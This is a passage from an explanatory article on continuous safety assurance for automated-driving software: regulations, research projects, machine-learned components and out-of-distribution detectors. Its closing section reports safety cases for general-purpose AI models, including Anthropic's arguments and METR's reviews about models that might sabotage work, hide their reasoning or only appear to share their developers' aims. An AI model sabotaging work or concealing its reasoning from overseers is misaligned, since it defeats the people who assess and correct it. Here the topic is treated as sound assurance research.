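UN Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, requires the manufacturer to operate an approved software update management system and to record whether each update affects a type-approved system. If an update changes something the approval covers, the manufacturer must involve the approval authority, which may have to extend the approval or grant a new one. The manufacturer can release other updates under its own procedures. Contract checks could give the manufacturer a documented reason for saying which systems and variants an update affects. But even with an up-to-date assurance case, the manufacturer would still have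 to wait for the authority's decision on updates that need one.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the type-approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles and requires manufacturers to monitor these systems in use and report safety problems. Cassel and colleagues list it among the rules that new verification methods must satisfy. Nouri and colleagues point to Article 9 of the EU AI Act, which requires continuous risk management. However, the Act as adopted in 2024 does not apply that article directly to type-approved vehicles, and leaves such requirements to vehicle legislation.

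Industry guidance is also starting to cover the period after release. ISO/TS 5083:2025, a technical specification for automated driving, covers the whole lifecycle. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) draws on it, and its post-deployment activities include an impact assessment and a safety case update. In April 2026, Connected Automated Driving reported that the EU-funded project CERTAIN was working to put safety assessment of vehicles in use into practice.

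Assessors would also have to change how they work. Zeller proposes giving the independent assessor a formal role in the development schedule, with continuous access to documents and models and time reserved for reviewing each release. Nouri and colleagues suggest automating repetitive checks, such as confirming that the required evidence exists and measuring how much the tests cover.

### Projects still under way

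Volvo Cars coordinates ASSERTED, the project behind Nouri's studies. Vinnova's *ASSERTED* page lists the project as running from November 2021 to November 2026, with plans for validation in an industrial setting. Nouri's doctoral thesis from August 2026, *Accelerating DevSafeOps for Autonomous Driving via Generative-AI and Synthetic Data*, addresses the hazard analysis that Zeller had left to people. Nouri developed and evaluated a prototype in which several language-model agents each carry out part of the analysis. An early version used GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. The prototype could shorten a step that contracts barely address, but Nouri and colleagues say that engineers must review such output. They also warn that a model may do well on a published example because the example was in its training data.

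The project closest to the 2019 process is VERSACE, which runs from 1 November 2025 to 31 January 2028. According to SAFER's *VERSACE* page, the partners include Volvo Cars, Aptiv, Magna and the truck maker TRATON. They plan a contract-based framework that connects requirements, verification and safety arguments at every level of the system. They also want to set acceptance criteria and test methods several releases in advance, much as Warg proposed with forward-looking assurance cases.

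VERSACE adds falsification, in which engineers search for situations that break their assumptions. In the positioning example, they might look for roads where correction data arrive too late, instead of only confirming that the component works when the data arrive on time. The project also promises practical methods for industrial adoption and a roadmap for tools that partly automate maintaining a safety case. Several vehicle makers and suppliers are taking part, so it could provide the industrial trial that the 2019 process still lacks.

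## Does the approach work when components are machine-learned?

The approach works only partly for machine-learned components. Dividing the case into fragments still helps engineers see which parts of the case need new evidence when such a component changes. But contracts for these components are hard to write, and a passed contract check is weaker evidence than it is for conventional software.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) explains that a machine-learned component gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from source code that engineers write to a specification. Engineers choose the architecture of a neural network, which then learns its internal connections, usually from large amounts of labelled data. Automated driving systems use such networks to interpret camera, lidar and radar data.

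### Why retraining is hard to confine to one fragment

When a programmer edits conventional code, other engineers can read the changed lines and trace which functions use them. They may still miss an effect, as with the security patch that delayed each position, but they know where to look. Retraining a component can alter millions of parameters at once, and engineers usually can't match any one of them to a requirement. The component's interface may stay the same, so that it still takes in images and returns a list of objects in the same format and with the same delay, but it may respond differently to kinds of images that nobody listed in the contract or the test plan.

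The following figures are invented. Suppose the highway autopilot has a camera component that recognises what is on the road ahead, and engineers test every version on the same 100,000 images. Most show ordinary traffic, but 1,000 show a person on foot, perhaps beside a broken-down car.

| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 99,000 images of traffic | 2,970 (3%) | 1,980 (2%) |
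| Errors on 1,000 images of people | 50 (5%) | 120 (12%) |
| All errors | 3,020 | 2,100 |
| Average accuracy | 96.98% | 97.90% |

The retrained version makes about 30% fewer errors overall but misses more than twice as many people. It would pass a contract that guarantees only average accuracy, set at 96.5%. A separate limit of 6% for people would catch the problem, but engineers can set such limits only for groups they have thought of.

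Small groups are also hard to test. Suppose 20 of the images show someone kneeling to change a wheel, and the number missed rises from one to three. A component whose true miss rate was still 5% would miss three or more of the 20 about 8% of the time, so the engineers can't be confident that the true rate has risen.

Retraining a component can also affect software that nobody has changed. If the old version tended to miss a person in only one image at a time, the driving function could fill the gap from the images before and after. If the retrained version misses people for a second at a time, the same driving function may react too late, even if the total number of misses is unchanged.

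### What the 2025 review concludes about contracts

In *Complementary Discussion for Challenge Classification*, a companion to their 2025 review, Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren judge safety methods against eight challenges of automated driving. One challenge is frequent releases. Contracts help with this because clear interfaces keep the parts of a system separate, but the authors question whether contracts can scale to an automated driving system, whose functions are highly interwoven.

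They find contracts even harder to apply to machine-learned components, because a small change in the input can greatly change the output. For example, a few marks on a road sign might make a network mistake it for a different sign. The positioning contract can cover countless situations with one short condition, at least six visible satellites, because engineers understand how the number of satellites affects the error. No comparable condition separates the images that a network handles well from those it doesn't. In *Collection of research gaps*, another companion document, Gyllenhammar and colleagues describe test results for such components as "non-interpolatable". If a network recognises a person at 40 and 60 metres, engineers can't infer that it will do so at 50.

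They classify machine learning as an "obstacle" for contracts, along with the interwoven functions. They reserve a more serious label, "fundamental challenge", for the uncertain environment, the behaviour of other road users, and the system's responsibility for every driving decision. Contracts would therefore remain difficult at the boundary between the vehicle and the road even if every component were conventional software. These judgements are based on a literature review and don't show how much extra work each difficulty causes.

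Engineers could instead write a statistical guarantee, such as "the component misses at most 6% of people, on images like those in the test set". The replacement rule still works, but the assumption now concerns a whole population of images. A car can count its visible satellites, but it can't detect from one image whether the mix of images has changed. If the manufacturer starts selling the car in a foggier country, the 6% figure may no longer hold, even though neither the component nor its contract has changed.

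### Restrictions, monitors and staged release

One response is to restrict where and when the system may drive. If the autopilot works only in daylight on certified roads, engineers have fewer situations to cover. Gyllenhammar and colleagues add that precise limits could also help define which inputs count as unfamiliar. But the system needs a safe way to stop or reduce its performance when it reaches a limit. When a manufacturer changes the limits, engineers must revise these fallback strategies too, and Gyllenhammar and colleagues expect that most of the analysis cannot be fully automated. A manufacturer that launches cautiously and adds use cases later would therefore face a laborious update each time it widened the limits.

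Engineers can also add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the learned one while the car is driving. For example, if the radar detects an obstacle where the camera component reports a clear road, the monitor could slow the car. Gyllenhammar and colleagues think good supervision might reduce the assurance work needed before release. But the safety case then depends partly on the monitor, so engineers need evidence that it works and doesn't fail in the same situations as the camera component.

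In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues propose attaching monitors to individual claims in an assurance case. If a monitor detects a violated assumption, or confidence in a claim falls below a threshold such as 0.95, software marks the claim as reopened. After an update, an impact analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and engineers decide which evidence to renew first based on its cost and importance for safety. So far, the researchers have implemented only the design-time part of the framework, which they demonstrated on a scenario with a robot inspecting a nuclear storage facility.

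A manufacturer could also release a retrained component to a small share of its cars first. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 50 kilometres a day for 20 days, a total of one million kilometres, without a serious failure. If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, the manufacturer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about three per million kilometres. This would reveal a severe deterioration, but fatal crashes are much rarer. With monthly releases, the next version would arrive before the cars had driven far enough to provide much evidence about them.

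Gyllenhammar and colleagues likewise doubt that field tests are feasible with frequent releases. They discuss extreme value theory, a statistical method that estimates how often very rare events occur from data on less extreme ones, such as near misses. The method gets more information from each kilometre driven, but the data must still represent the conditions in which the system will drive. Collecting such data for each version may take too long.

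### Warg's work on unfamiliar inputs

*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) notes that a neural network's accuracy usually drops significantly on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to recognise such inputs so that the car can treat the network's output with caution.

In a paper supported by SALIENCE4CAV, Henriksson, Warg and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, analyse how this technique could support a safety argument. They start from a gap between the quality measures that machine-learning engineers use and the safety requirements for a vehicle, and propose three uses for detection:

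- **Deciding on release.** The developer sets a limit on how often the detector may report unfamiliar inputs in the intended operating conditions. If it reports them too often, the software is not ready.
- **Choosing and widening the operating conditions.** The developer adds unfamiliar samples to the training and development loop, so that the system can later handle more situations.
- **Protecting the car on the road.** After a sequence of unfamiliar inputs, the car considers moving to a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop.

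The release criterion works only if the detector is good, because a detector that never reported anything would also stay below the limit. The second use leads to more updates, since each batch of new samples triggers retraining, after which the developer has to reassess the component.

The third use depends on a sequence of images because single images produce far too many false alarms to stop for each one. If a camera takes 30 images a second, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises 18 false alarms a minute. If the errors were independent, the probability of five in a row would be only one in ten billion. But consecutive images are almost identical, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and engineers have to measure how long these runs are.

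Henriksson, Warg and colleagues say they show possible uses, and their abstract reports no measured results. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, by Henriksson and Berger, provides some experimental evidence. They tested three networks that label every pixel of a street image, all trained on the Cityscapes dataset, on four automotive datasets. Their detector describes each class, such as "road" or "person", by the average and spread of the values the network typically computes for it. It then measures how far a new pixel's values are from the average for its predicted class and rejects the network's answer if the distance is too large.

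Rejecting doubtful answers greatly reduced the risk of misclassification, even on datasets the networks had not seen. It also lowered coverage, meaning the networks gave usable answers for fewer pixels. A car with a strict detector may therefore have to slow down more often or rely on its other sensors. It is unclear how far such results apply to other detectors and conditions. *A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) criticises earlier driving studies for testing a narrow range of detectors under limited conditions.

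Out-of-distribution detection might not catch the problem in the table above. If the training data include people on foot, the detector may correctly classify them as in-distribution even though the retrained network misses 12% of them. Engineers still need to test the network separately on groups that matter for safety.

### Why the detector needs updating too

A detector compares new inputs with the data behind a particular version of a network, so retraining can make it obsolete. In a simplified example with invented numbers, the old network computes a value for each image, and the values for "person" average 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The detector accepts values within three standard deviations of the average, from 4 to 16. After retraining, the average is 30 and the standard deviation is 5, so a matching detector would accept values from 15 to 45.

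The old detector, if the manufacturer keeps it, will reject a typical image of a person, with a value of 30, as unfamiliar. That error is inconvenient but easy to notice. It is more dangerous for the detector to accept an unfamiliar object. An unfamiliar object with a value of 12 is well outside the new range, but the old detector accepts it, so the car relies on an answer it should have rejected.

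An updated detector may not work as well as before. In Henriksson's thesis, *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*, small variations in a network's parameters greatly affected detection performance. Engineers therefore have to test the new network and detector together and renew the evidence for both.

Gyllenhammar and colleagues don't see this as a barrier to frequent releases, since engineers can update the detector alongside the network using the same data. But each update takes resources, and showing that the detector itself is reliable enough is still an unsolved problem. If the network keeps learning inside the vehicle, the vehicle also has to update the detector on board. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) identifies detection techniques for use throughout the machine-learning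 lifecycle. In a continuous assurance case, the network and its detector should therefore share a fragment, or at least a version number, so that nobody can release one with outdated evidence for the other.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

The 2019 paper does not discuss general-purpose AI models, such as the language models behind chatbots. But developers also replace these models often, and researchers have proposed safety cases for them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which covers the most capable models, warns that harm is especially hard to predict because the models' workings are opaque and their uses open-ended. It also calls for research on when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment.

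In December 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed "dynamic" safety cases for such models, with software that helps developers revise the case as the system changes. They drew on methods used for autonomous vehicles. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) also draws on established safety engineering. Its case study covers models that only appear to share their developers' aims, and models that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

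Arguments about these models often depend on what a model cannot do. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 model posed very little risk of sabotage. Two of its three general claims were that the model was unreliable at highly complex tasks and could not reliably hide its reasoning while doing them. The evaluation group METR broadly agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and accepted that the conclusion also covered later models within a stated scope. But METR wanted Anthropic to spell out which evidence was critical, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out differently. Engineers need this information to do a change impact analysis.

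Anthropic more explicitly limited its February 2026 argument about automated research, which applied only to Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model", according to METR (2026). METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion even for those models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), by METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, examines a newer argument. The review was fairly lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models had been low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training.

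This finding suggests, although METR does not say so, that Anthropic would have to re-examine the argument whenever a more capable model replaces the old one. In contract terms, "the model cannot do this" is an assumption that the new model may violate even if its interface and safeguards stay the same. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that capabilities may change suddenly with scale.

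The timing of the review also matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its June 2026 progress report, METR favours assessing a whole company regularly over assessing a single model at its public release. Regular assessments can cover models a company uses only internally, but a large jump in capability between two assessments would still call for an extra one.
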